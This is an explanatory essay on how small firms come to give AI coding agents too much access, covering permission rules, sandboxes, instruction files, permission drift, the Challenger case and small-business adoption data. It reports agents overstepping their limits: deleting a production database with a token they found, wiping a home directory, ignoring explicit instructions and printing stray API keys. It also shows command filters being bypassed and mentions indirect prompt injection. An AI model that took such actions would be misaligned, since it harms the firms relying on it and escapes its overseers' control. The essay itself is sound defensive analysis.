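# How small organizations come to give AI agents too much access

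## What an agent is permitted to do, and when that is too much

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or use online services for a user. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are the best-known kind. An agent is only useful if it has access to things a business relies on, such as source code, customer records or servers. A small organization (here, a firm or team of fewer than about 50 people, usually without security staff) can easily end up giving an agent more access than its work requires.

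Extra access does no harm by itself, but it lets a mistake do more damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and 42% of that group involved damage outside the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal documents, passwords and keys. Where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People post about accidents more than about uneventful use, so these figures describe the reported accidents but don't measure how often accidents happen.

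### From a request to a deleted file

Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in a project folder and asks it to remove last year's export file. A language model and a harness share the work. The harness is the program around the model that runs its tools, stores its settings and applies its safety controls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

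The harness sends the request to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model can only produce text and cannot access the disk directly. It responds with a tool call, a structured request to delete the file by running the shell command `rm exports/2025.csv`.

The harness then checks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code compares the command with the team's "deny" rules, then its "ask" rules, then its "allow" rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A team can also add hooks, small scripts that run before the rules are checked. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, the developer sees the command and can approve it once, approve it and not be asked about similar commands again, or refuse it. Another mode lets `rm` run without asking on anything inside the project folder.

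If the call passes, the harness sends the command to the computer's shell, which runs it with the developer's privileges. The operating system checks only whether the developer's account is allowed to delete that file. It has no record of what the developer asked for. The harness then returns the result to the model, which can issue another call. A session may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

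The harness usually checks the text of a command, but the damage depends on what the command does. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell reads an unescaped tilde as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. It is also common for a filter to block one command but allow another with the same effect. For example, a rule against `rm` does not stop a short Python script that deletes the same file, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program. Zhong and colleagues found filters that missed a command's real effect in 52 of their 290 reports.

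### Four things that set an agent's reach

The first is the user account. An agent on a developer's laptop normally starts out able to read, change and delete whatever the developer can. A sandbox can narrow this access by running the agent in an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, whatever it tries to do. But Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in sandbox in five of the eleven systems they studied, and the user has to switch on Claude Code's. Pi, one of the five, runs its built-in tools unconditionally with the permissions of whoever started it.

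Credentials extend that reach to other machines. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that its holder may act, and most services accept it from an agent as readily as from its owner. An agent can also use a credential that nobody meant to give it. The agent that deleted a production database at PocketOS, a small software firm, used a token it had found. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes an experiment on coding agents in which the test setup accidentally left keys for four AI vendors in the environment of every run. One agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No run used another vendor's key, and the test network gave the agents no route to other vendors' services, but every agent could read keys that its task did not need.

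Many agents can gain new tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking them to outside programs and online services. One connection can add a whole set of actions at once. Claude Code's rules let a team allow every tool from a connected code-hosting service, or only those whose names begin with `get_`. The first rule is quicker to write, but it may let the agent delete as well as read.

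The last item is the set of rules on when the agent must ask for approval. These rules differ in kind from the other three items. In Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, modes determine whether a person sees an action before it runs, while sandboxes determine what the action can touch once it runs. The rules still belong on the list because an agent that needs a person's approval for each deletion has less freedom to delete than one that does not, even if both run under the same account.

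### Why "do not touch production" is not a permission

Many teams try to limit an agent with a plain-text file of rules in the project, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. More than 40,000 open-source projects have adopted the AGENTS.md format, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026).

An instruction such as "do not touch production" (the live systems that customers use) influences which tool calls the model produces. A permission applies afterwards, when the harness checks the call. Anthropic states that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md do not change what Claude Code allows. If the model produces the forbidden command anyway, and no rule or sandbox blocks it, the command runs.

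Zhong and colleagues counted 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of them, the model ignored the instruction. In 28, the harness had condensed a long session to make room, and the instruction was lost from the model's working memory. Some reports involved both problems. A better model would not fix the second, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

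Instructions still have some effect. Yan, whose own study appears below, cites a 2026 review by Rashidi in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

Dhuri designed a preregistered experiment, published in November 2026, to compare the two kinds of limit directly. Three coding agents worked on small projects containing traps, including an off-limits address and a powerful access token in a file the task did not need. Some runs had a rules file and some did not. Dhuri switched off the agents' own approval requests. A simple filter, or gate, between the agents and a mock online service blocked a fixed list of requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate stopped every attempt.

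The experiment cannot show whether the rules file changes how often agents get through, because a scripting error meant that neither the runs with the file nor the runs without any file took place ungated at these boundaries. The samples were also too small for a verdict. Only one result suggests that the file may help. OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model, used the stray token successfully in all 5 runs without the file and in none of the 5 with it, although the gate blocked one attempt in the second group. Dhuri's conclusion that the file "acted as advice" is a fair reading, but the results don't establish it. The case for distinguishing instructions from permissions rests on how the software works, and the experiment at most illustrates it.

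Gates only work if somebody can list the forbidden requests in advance, as Dhuri acknowledges, and most of the rules teams write down are not like that. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found that Claude Code could enforce only 4.4% of their security rules with a built-in control and no extra code on the strictest standard, and about 16% on the loosest. Claude Code can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command, but it can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" this way because no built-in control reads the contents of a commit. The method missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and some teams may enforce their rules by other means. Still, the writer of a file can't tell from the file itself which rules have a control behind them.

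The harness often can't enforce a rule like "Do not touch production", because it may have no way to tell which systems are production. Some products give users no way to set a rule at all. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way to define permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

Keeping the production credential away from the agent is more reliable. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can misuse a credential that is not in the system, however capable the agent is.

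### When access is excessive

That advice is based on least privilege, the principle that a person or program should get only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The same paper traces the principle to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and explains that companies rarely followed it because they couldn't reissue an employee's permissions for every new task, so they granted them by job role. An agent's task arrives as text, which at least makes it possible to work out new permissions each time.

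Excessive permission is the gap between the access an agent holds and the access its current tasks need. If *H* is the set of actions the agent can take and *N* the set its tasks require, the excess is everything in *H* that is not in *N*. In the export-file example, each source of reach could contribute some:

| Source of reach | Access held | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Every file the developer can delete | One file in one folder |
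| Credentials | A database administrator's token in a settings file | None |
| Connected services | The company's email, connected for last month's task | None |
| Rules on asking | A saved rule that lets any `rm` command run unasked | Approval for one command |

Because *N* depends on the task, the same access can be right for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on instructions and code for agents, counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request did not authorize it or the task does not require it. A tool that the agent needs can also give it too much access. The export task, for example, requires a delete command, but not one that works on every folder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires a tool, what the agent may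 use it on, how much data it returns, and how much authority passes to any helper agent.

In practice, nobody knows *N* exactly in advance. Installing a software package may require writing to folders outside the project, and a limit that is too tight blocks legitimate work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) therefore proposes training agents to use less authority by penalizing only what goes beyond a *sufficient* set of permissions for the task. That seems the right standard for a small team too. It leaves some reasonable margin but does not justify giving an agent an administrator's token it doesn't use.

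Excess permissions also existed long before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. According to the paper, excess permissions persist because their holders mostly never use them. Agents may be more likely to use them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure.

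### Three routes to the same result

A team can arrive at excessive permission in more than one way, and the differences matter for what would have prevented it.

Sometimes an agent has too much access from the first day. Agents are valuable because they are flexible, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Products can also grant broad access by default. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, as shipped, allows nearly everything inside the project folder without asking.

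Sometimes an agent's access grows over time. A developer tired of answering the same question chooses "don't ask again", and the saved rule carries over to later sessions. The next week somebody adds a folder, and the week after that, a token. Permission drift, in the strict sense, is this growth through a series of small grants whose total nobody decided on. A single grant isn't drift, but it can also outlast its reason. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

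Sometimes an agent can do more without asking because the vendor changed a default. Claude Code sessions used to start in Manual mode unless the user chose otherwise. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start by default in auto mode on every plan, and a second model reviews actions in place of a person. After an update, a team that never picked a mode can therefore be using auto mode without having agreed to it.

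A snapshot of an agent's settings doesn't show which of these routes led to them. Two firms may grant identical permissions, one because it copied them from a tutorial on the first day and the other because it clicked "don't ask again" forty times. The 1% and 99.8% figures are also snapshots, so they show a great deal of excess access but not how it arose. To identify drift, one needs to know the original settings, the dates of later grants, the software versions in between, and whether anyone looked at the total. Deliberately giving an agent more freedom after reviewing three months of its work is not drift, even if it is a mistake.

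## Why uneventful use makes wider access seem safe

After three months of work without an accident, a team knows more about its agent than it did on the first day, but it can easily overestimate how much more. People tend to take an uneventful record as proof that the current access is safe, and then as a reason to grant a little more.

The best-known account of this habit is the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standards as normal. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she arrived at the idea while studying why NASA kept launching the space shuttle with a fault it knew about.

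### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was meant to back up the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

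On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. NASA did not discuss the damage at the review before the next flight. When a similar burn appeared in February 1984, engineers calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. That left a margin of about 5%, and NASA approved the next flight based on that margin. By 1984, NASA was planning for a certain amount of the erosion that had surprised it in 1981.

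In April 1985 an O-ring in another kind of joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum that a newer model had predicted. NASA placed a formal "launch constraint" on the boosters, then waived it six times in a row. A member of the Commission later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, that the agency had raised its limits as it saw more erosion. Mulloy agreed that it had in cases where the first seal had failed. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, compared the flights to Russian roulette because NASA took each safe return as a reason to lower its standards a little for the next flight.

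Vaughan began with much the same view. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that she wanted a case of an organization breaking its own rules, and that the Commission's report seemed to describe amoral, calculating managers. She then worked through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Thirteen months in, she examined the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules.

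For example, a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review before a launch, and a waiver was the signed document that permitted an exception after engineers finished that review. The commissioners mistakenly thought the waivers meant that NASA had ignored its own constraint. Feynman was also astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle parts, because a procedure written before the first launch required engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

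Vaughan found a sequence of five steps that repeated from flight to flight, rather than rule-breaking. Damage appeared, and engineers treated it as a sign of possible danger. NASA formally acknowledged the danger. Engineers analyzed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, which became a precedent when the mission came back safely. Later decisions started from that precedent instead of the original expectation of no damage. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who opposed the final launch had helped to write the earlier assessments.

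In *System Effects*, a later chapter on Challenger and the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, Vaughan explains why the warnings were hard to read at the time. Some flights returned with less damage after a repair, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some damage had an unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it came to accept ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

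Two other conditions kept the sequence going. NASA staff had tight budgets and a crowded launch schedule, and they regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering. Information also lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. In February 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, an 18-page briefing included a warning that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the seals. The one-page version that reached the top-level review did not mention temperature.

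The Commission and Vaughan mostly agree about what NASA did but disagree about why. Vaughan's account draws on more of the record, although she, like the Commission, was reconstructing decisions whose outcome she already knew. Her account is also less comfortable for a small firm, because it does not attribute the decisions to rule-breaking, which implies that telling staff to follow the rules would not be enough.

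### Drift without formal decisions

NASA held a formal review before every flight, but few small firms hold a similar one before they give an agent another permission. Two other accounts of drift therefore describe small firms better.

The first comes from Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied an accident in April 1994 in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook describes "practical drift", in which people slowly depart from written procedure because each group adapts the rules to its own work. Orders said that fighters should sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters routinely went in first. Such adaptations cause no trouble while the groups have little to do with each other, but they become dangerous when one group relies on another having followed the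 written rule.

The same thing could easily happen with an agent. A founder may believe that the developers approve every command, because the firm set the agent up that way, but the developers stopped months ago for good reasons. The founder then connects the agent to the customer database, relying on a check that no longer happens.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained why small changes tend to add up rather than cancel out. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured work as moving inside three boundaries. The organization goes broke if work crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary and workers push it away from the second, which tends to move it toward the third. People notice costs and workload every day, but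 they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

In a five-person firm, the same people feel both pressures. Each approval request interrupts someone and each new permission removes an interruption, so people see the benefit of wider access within minutes. Nothing comparable pushes toward narrower access. Neither Snook nor Rasmussen studied software agents, so their work offers a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how often it operates. It does suggest that drift can happen without carelessness or a formal decision.

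### What people conclude from a near miss

A near miss should be useful because it reveals a weakness with little or no harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people learn from near misses in this way.

In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Some participants were students, and others were NASA employees and contractors. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one with the success, but the manager whose project failed got significantly different ratings. Luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure, so the participants were judging the outcome more than the decision.

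In a second set of studies, participants who received information about a near miss chose a riskier option than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this could be sensible updating, since a near miss might show that the system is sturdier than it looked. Their analysis suggested instead that people *felt* less at risk after a near miss but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone might give the same estimate as before and still behave as if the danger had decreased.

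*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and take more risks. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened can make people more careful.

Near misses with an agent can be hard to notice. A developer whose agent printed stray keys at work, as one did in Dhuri's experiment, would see a finished task and perhaps a few lines of output that nobody scrolls back to read. A team that did notice would probably remove the keys only if it focused on their having been on the screen, rather than on the lack of harm.

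These experiments measured single judgments about described situations. They did not follow a team through months of small decisions, and the choices did not affect participants' workloads. They do support one part of the explanation, that a lucky outcome can make people accept more risk without changing their estimate of the odds.

### The same sequence with an agent

Suppose a five-person firm lets an agent edit one project folder, and later lets it use a test database too. The table compares this invented but ordinary series of events with NASA's.

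| Step | Shuttle boosters | Agent in a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Gas burns part of an O-ring | Asked to correct a report, the agent changes a table in the test database |
| Acknowledgment | Thiokol files a problem report | A developer mentions it in the team chat |
| Review | Engineers calculate how much erosion a ring can survive | The developer checks the table and finds nothing lost |
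| Acceptance | NASA approves a flight with some erosion | The developer saves a rule that lets the agent run database commands unasked |
| Uneventful use | The shuttle returns, and the limit becomes a precedent | A month goes by, and database access is part of the normal setup |

The next request might be for a connection to the live customer database. This is a modest step from the agent's current access, since it already runs database commands every day, but a very large one from the single folder it started with. The team is likely to compare the request with the current access, because they can see those settings and the original ones probably aren't written down anywhere.

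The parallel is inexact in several ways. NASA accepted risk through analysis, meetings and signatures, while a developer can accept a standing permission with one keystroke. Engineers could take a booster apart after a flight and measure the burn on its O-rings, but an agent that reads a file it did not need leaves the file unchanged. The small firm does have the advantage that a developer can delete a saved rule in a minute, whereas some of the better O-ring fixes would have taken years.

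Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes its main passages. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though models do not consistently follow instructions, and that this is especially dangerous when there is an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers become less careful or drop human oversight, and take the lack of a successful attack as proof of good security.

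This argument draws on a practitioner's experience and contains no measurements. It does add a factor missing from the shuttle case, where nobody was trying to make the O-rings fail. A clean record against attackers may only mean that nobody has tried yet, and the number of attempts can jump overnight. Rehberger's focus on vendors also matters for small firms, which take on a vendor's tolerance for risk along with its default settings. Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, sums up "deviance" as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. Ignoring safety protocols is closer to the Commission's reading of Challenger than to Vaughan's.

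In a longer treatment from September 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues compare today's leading AI laboratories with the organizations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

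The Boeing case most resembles the way an agent's access grows. The crashes involved MCAS, flight control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare conditions. During development, the company widened the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. The final system could do far more than the original design.

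Barkett and colleagues call their work "conceptual rather than empirical". The cases they chose have unusually full records, and all ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. It found signs of the same dynamics in every industry, so NASA is less likely to have been a special case.

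The argument also concerns a handful of very large developers, and only part of it carries over to a firm of ten. Such a firm certainly faces pressure to produce, and it can draw false assurance from past success as easily as NASA did. It probably has no independent oversight to erode. Secrecy takes a simpler form, such as a saved rule on one developer's laptop that the rest of the team has never seen. Vaughan thought it took all of these factors together to explain NASA's decisions, so the presence of one or two is not enough to assume that her full explanation applies.

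### What 300 clean sessions rule out

How much evidence of safety does an uneventful record provide? Suppose a firm has run 300 agent sessions without harm. Assume for now that each session has the same chance *p* of causing harm, independent of the others. The chance of getting through all 300 without harm is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If *p* is 1%, that works out at about 4.9%. A record this clean would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or higher, and in the usual statistical language, the 300 sessions rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* sessions without harm rule out rates above roughly 3 divided by *n*. They leave everything below that open:

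| True share of harmful sessions | Chance of 300 sessions without harm |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

Five people who each run four sessions a day will reach 300 sessions in three weeks. At that pace, a rate just under the 1% limit would still mean about one harmful session a week. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the firm would need about 3,000 clean sessions, or 30 weeks of work.

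The shuttle had a much shorter record of 24 flights without losing a vehicle before Challenger. Vaughan reports that the Commission found this record strengthened NASA's belief that the shuttle was operational rather than experimental. By the same formula, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12% per launch.

The assumptions behind the calculation also tend to make the record look better than it is. The record includes only harm that somebody noticed, and a leaked key or a subtly wrong figure in a customer's account can go unnoticed for months. If a developer was reading each request, the 300 sessions show how the agent and the developer performed together, and the developer may have refused a few bad commands. Once the firm stops requiring approval, it relies on the agent alone, and it has no record of how the agent performs without review. The vendor may also have replaced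 the model partway through the 300 sessions.

Widening access also raises the possible loss. Suppose one session in a thousand goes badly wrong, a rate that 300 clean sessions cannot rule out. If the agent can edit only a folder the firm has backed up, a bad session might cost $200 in lost time. If the agent has an administrator's token for the customer database, a bad session might cost $100,000. The average loss per session rises from 20 cents to $100, even though the agent is no more likely to make a mistake. These amounts are invented, but a firm can substitute its own.

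The chance of a mistake may also change, since new tools give the agent new ways to fail. The firm has run all 300 sessions at the old level of access and none at the new one.

NASA had a similar gap in its evidence on the night before the Challenger launch. Managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had heat damage and saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. They had left out the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission included every flight and found damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F, more than 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed the trend, but no number of launches in mild weather could have shown that the seals would hold in the cold.

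### When wider access is ordinary learning

A serious objection to this argument is that giving more trust after good results is how people normally learn. A firm lets a new employee deploy software after a few months of careful work, and nobody calls that deviance. The 300 clean sessions are also evidence. If the agent caused harm in 5% of sessions, the chance of such a record would be about one in five million, so the firm can be confident that the actual rate is below 5%. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, as with edits to files that have saved copies, this may be all the evidence the firm needs. Requiring approval for every edit would then waste time and might use up attention that riskier requests deserve.

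The objection is right that a wider permission proves nothing by itself. Surveys in which developers report checking less carefully, and usage data in which experienced users let agents do more without asking, are consistent with both normalization and learning. Barkett and colleagues face the same difficulty with AI laboratories, whose revised safety policies could reflect either one. They suggest that changes due to learning should follow new information about safety, while changes due to normalization should follow competitive events. A small firm can likewise check whether access grew after a test or in the week before a deadline.

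NASA's history is a useful check on each of the next four criteria, because NASA could have claimed to meet most of them.

One safeguard is a written reason for each change in access. A sentence or two is enough if whoever grants the access writes it at the time and includes what the agent can now do, which task needs it and what evidence supports the change. This makes it easier to notice when the only argument for wider access is that nothing has gone wrong yet. However, NASA had written reasons for every flight, and they did not prevent the drift because each one built on the last. The note should therefore compare the new access with the agent's original access as well as with last month's settings.

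Testing an agent at the new level of access gives stronger evidence of safety than running more sessions at the old one. Before connecting an agent to a live database, a firm could give it a copy and set it awkward tasks, including an ambiguous request to delete old records and a document containing a hostile instruction. The test has to resemble the real conditions. Thiokol test-fired its motors horizontally, although they flew upright, and the Commission criticized the testing partly for that reason.

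The firm should also replace any safeguard it removes. If a person will no longer see each command, the firm might put the agent in a sandbox, keep backups that the agent cannot reach or issue a token that allows reading but not deleting. It then has to check that the new protection works. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second O-ring as a dependable backup, yet managers and engineers kept relying on it for years. NASA's leak test for the seals probably made matters worse. Technicians pumped air into the joints, and NASA raised the pressure to make the test more dependable, but the air apparently blew holes in the protective putty. Only one of the first nine flights had damage to the main booster joints, but after NASA adopted the highest pressure, more than half of flights did.

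The last and probably most telling sign is a willingness to narrow access again. If good months lead to more access but bad months lead only to an apology and a new line in the instructions file, access is not really based on results. It helps to agree beforehand on what would reverse a grant, for example that the agent loses its database token if it changes a table outside its task. NASA's launch constraint was a rule of this sort, but NASA waived it before every remaining flight.

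These four signs are inferences from a few well-studied accidents and from the arithmetic above. Showing that using them prevents harm would require a comparison between teams. But a firm can apply them with little effort and without treating every new permission as a mistake.

### Teams that never had a standard

Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance," requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had thousands of pages of standards, but a small firm may have connected its first agent without anyone writing a rule, so the term may not apply to it.

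Barkett and colleagues answer that where no mature standard exists, common practice becomes the baseline, so behavior that would look deviant in an older industry becomes the norm. This describes the danger well, but it stretches the concept, because nobody can depart from a standard that is defined as whatever people happen to do.

By an outside standard such as least privilege, a firm that gives its agent an administrator's token on the first day has granted too much access. But it has not normalized anything, because it never had a stricter practice to abandon. Vendors' defaults are a poor standard because vendors change them, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's.

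Some firms have an unwritten standard. If everyone read each command carefully in the first weeks and regarded that as the proper way to work, then approving commands unread departs from that standard, and Vaughan's term fits. If a firm never had that habit, *permission drift* is more accurate. Rasmussen's model applies in both cases because his accident boundary does not depend on a firm's rules. A firm with no working backup will lose any data that gets deleted, whether or not it had a backup policy.

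A firm with no standard for access can still read too much into 300 uneventful sessions, and the mistake is harder to catch because the firm has nothing to compare its current settings with. It can set a standard in a few minutes on the day it sets up the agent by writing down what the agent can reach, what it needs for its first task, and a rule for changing the list, such as "anything else needs a reason and an end date".

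## Adopting agents with little money, time or security staff

Listing what a new agent can access may take only a few minutes, but someone has to know it is worth doing, and in a firm of five that person is usually busy with something else. "A Small Business Is Not a Little Big Business", a 1981 Harvard Business Review article by John Welsh and Jerry White, offers an explanation. According to a summary in Business News, an Australian outlet, small firms have different management problems from large ones because they lack money, time, employees, equipment and managerial talent, and they can't easily survive a strategic mistake. Later researchers call this condition resource poverty.

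A firm that can't afford another employee has a strong reason to want an agent, which costs far less, but it also has little time or money to spend on limiting what the agent can do.

### What the adoption studies measured

Later researchers used surveys to test parts of Welsh and White's argument about management. In *An Integrated Model of Information Systems Adoption in Small Businesses*, Thong (1999) sent a questionnaire to 166 small businesses about their use of information systems. A firm was more likely to adopt a system if its chief executive was innovative and knew something about computing, and if the system looked useful, simple and compatible with the firm's existing work. Larger firms and those with more knowledgeable employees were also more likely to adopt one. Competition had no direct effect on adoption.

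Thong also separated the decision to adopt from the extent of adoption. The chief executive's traits and the qualities of the system helped to predict the decision but did not affect the extent, which depended mainly on the size of the business and what its employees knew. By analogy, one enthusiastic founder may be enough to bring an agent into a firm, but the staff's knowledge would determine how much work it does. The analogy doesn't extend to access, because someone who knows little about computing might use an agent for a single task and still run it from an account that can delete everything.

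*Executive Decisions About Adoption of Information Technology in Small Business*, which covers 162 firms with 25 to 200 employees, partly disagrees with Thong. Executives based their decisions on the consequences they expected for the firm, what other people expected of them, and whether they had the resources to overcome obstacles. The characteristics of the executive and the firm had no separate effect. Both results could be right if innovative executives expect more benefits. Other people's expectations mattered more in larger firms. The study did not cover security, but if the same pattern holds there, the smallest firms feel the least outside pressure to control an agent's access.

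Small firms often rely on outsiders for knowledge they lack. *Top management support, external expertise and information systems implementation in small businesses* (Thong, Yap and Raman, 1996) suggested that consultants and vendors may matter more to a small firm's new system than support from its own management. *Resource constraints and information systems implementation in Singaporean small businesses* (Thong, 2001) used data from 114 firms to test a model based on Welsh and White's argument. Firms with successful systems tended to have adequate investment, knowledgeable and involved users, and a supportive chief executive, but effective outside experts were the most important factor.

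Small firms usually adopt an agent without hiring a consultant. A developer subscribes and starts work the same afternoon, so the only outside expertise the firm gets may be the vendor's documentation and default settings. In the 1990s, a firm that didn't know how to secure a new system probably often couldn't install it either. Agents are easy to install, but setting sensible limits on them still takes some knowledge.

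The technology-organization-environment framework is a broader way to sort the influences on adoption. According to TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework*, DePietro, Wiarda and Fleischer wrote the 1990 book chapter in which it appeared, though researchers often credit it to the book's editors, Tornatzky and Fleischer. The technological context covers the tools a firm has and those it could get. The organizational context covers its size, structure, people and spare resources ("slack"). The environmental context covers competitors, the wider economy and regulation.

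The framework contains no measurements and does not predict whether a given firm will adopt anything. It is useful here mainly as a reminder that a firm's size is only one of many influences on adoption. *Organizational Slack and Information Technology Innovation Adoption in SMEs*, by Franquesa and Brandyberry, examined 2,296 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in the United States and found that the links between slack (spare resources) and innovation seen in larger firms did not hold well. A finding about large companies therefore can't be applied to a firm of five just by assuming a smaller budget.

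### How many small firms have an agent

Official statistics show that small firms are less likely than large ones to use AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports on a survey asking businesses whether they had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees said they had, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to August 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

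The gap is wider in the OECD (2026) figures for 2025, which put AI use at 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large ones. According to ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, the gap also grew by 11 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Small firms more than doubled their use of AI in that time, but large firms started from a higher base of 30.4%.

These surveys count a shop owner who drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a developer whose agent runs commands on a server. The best official evidence on agents comes from *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), an OECD survey of 2,018 SMEs in twelve countries. It found that 61% used AI, but three-quarters of those used simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. Fewer than one in ten used the more complex, tailored kinds of AI that include agents.

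The OECD reached these firms through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most. The averages also give every country equal weight, so 23 American firms count for as much as 1,376 Japanese ones. Bianchini and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative. Even so, the finding that few small firms use agents probably holds for late 2025, because a sample of online sellers would tend to overstate the use of agents.

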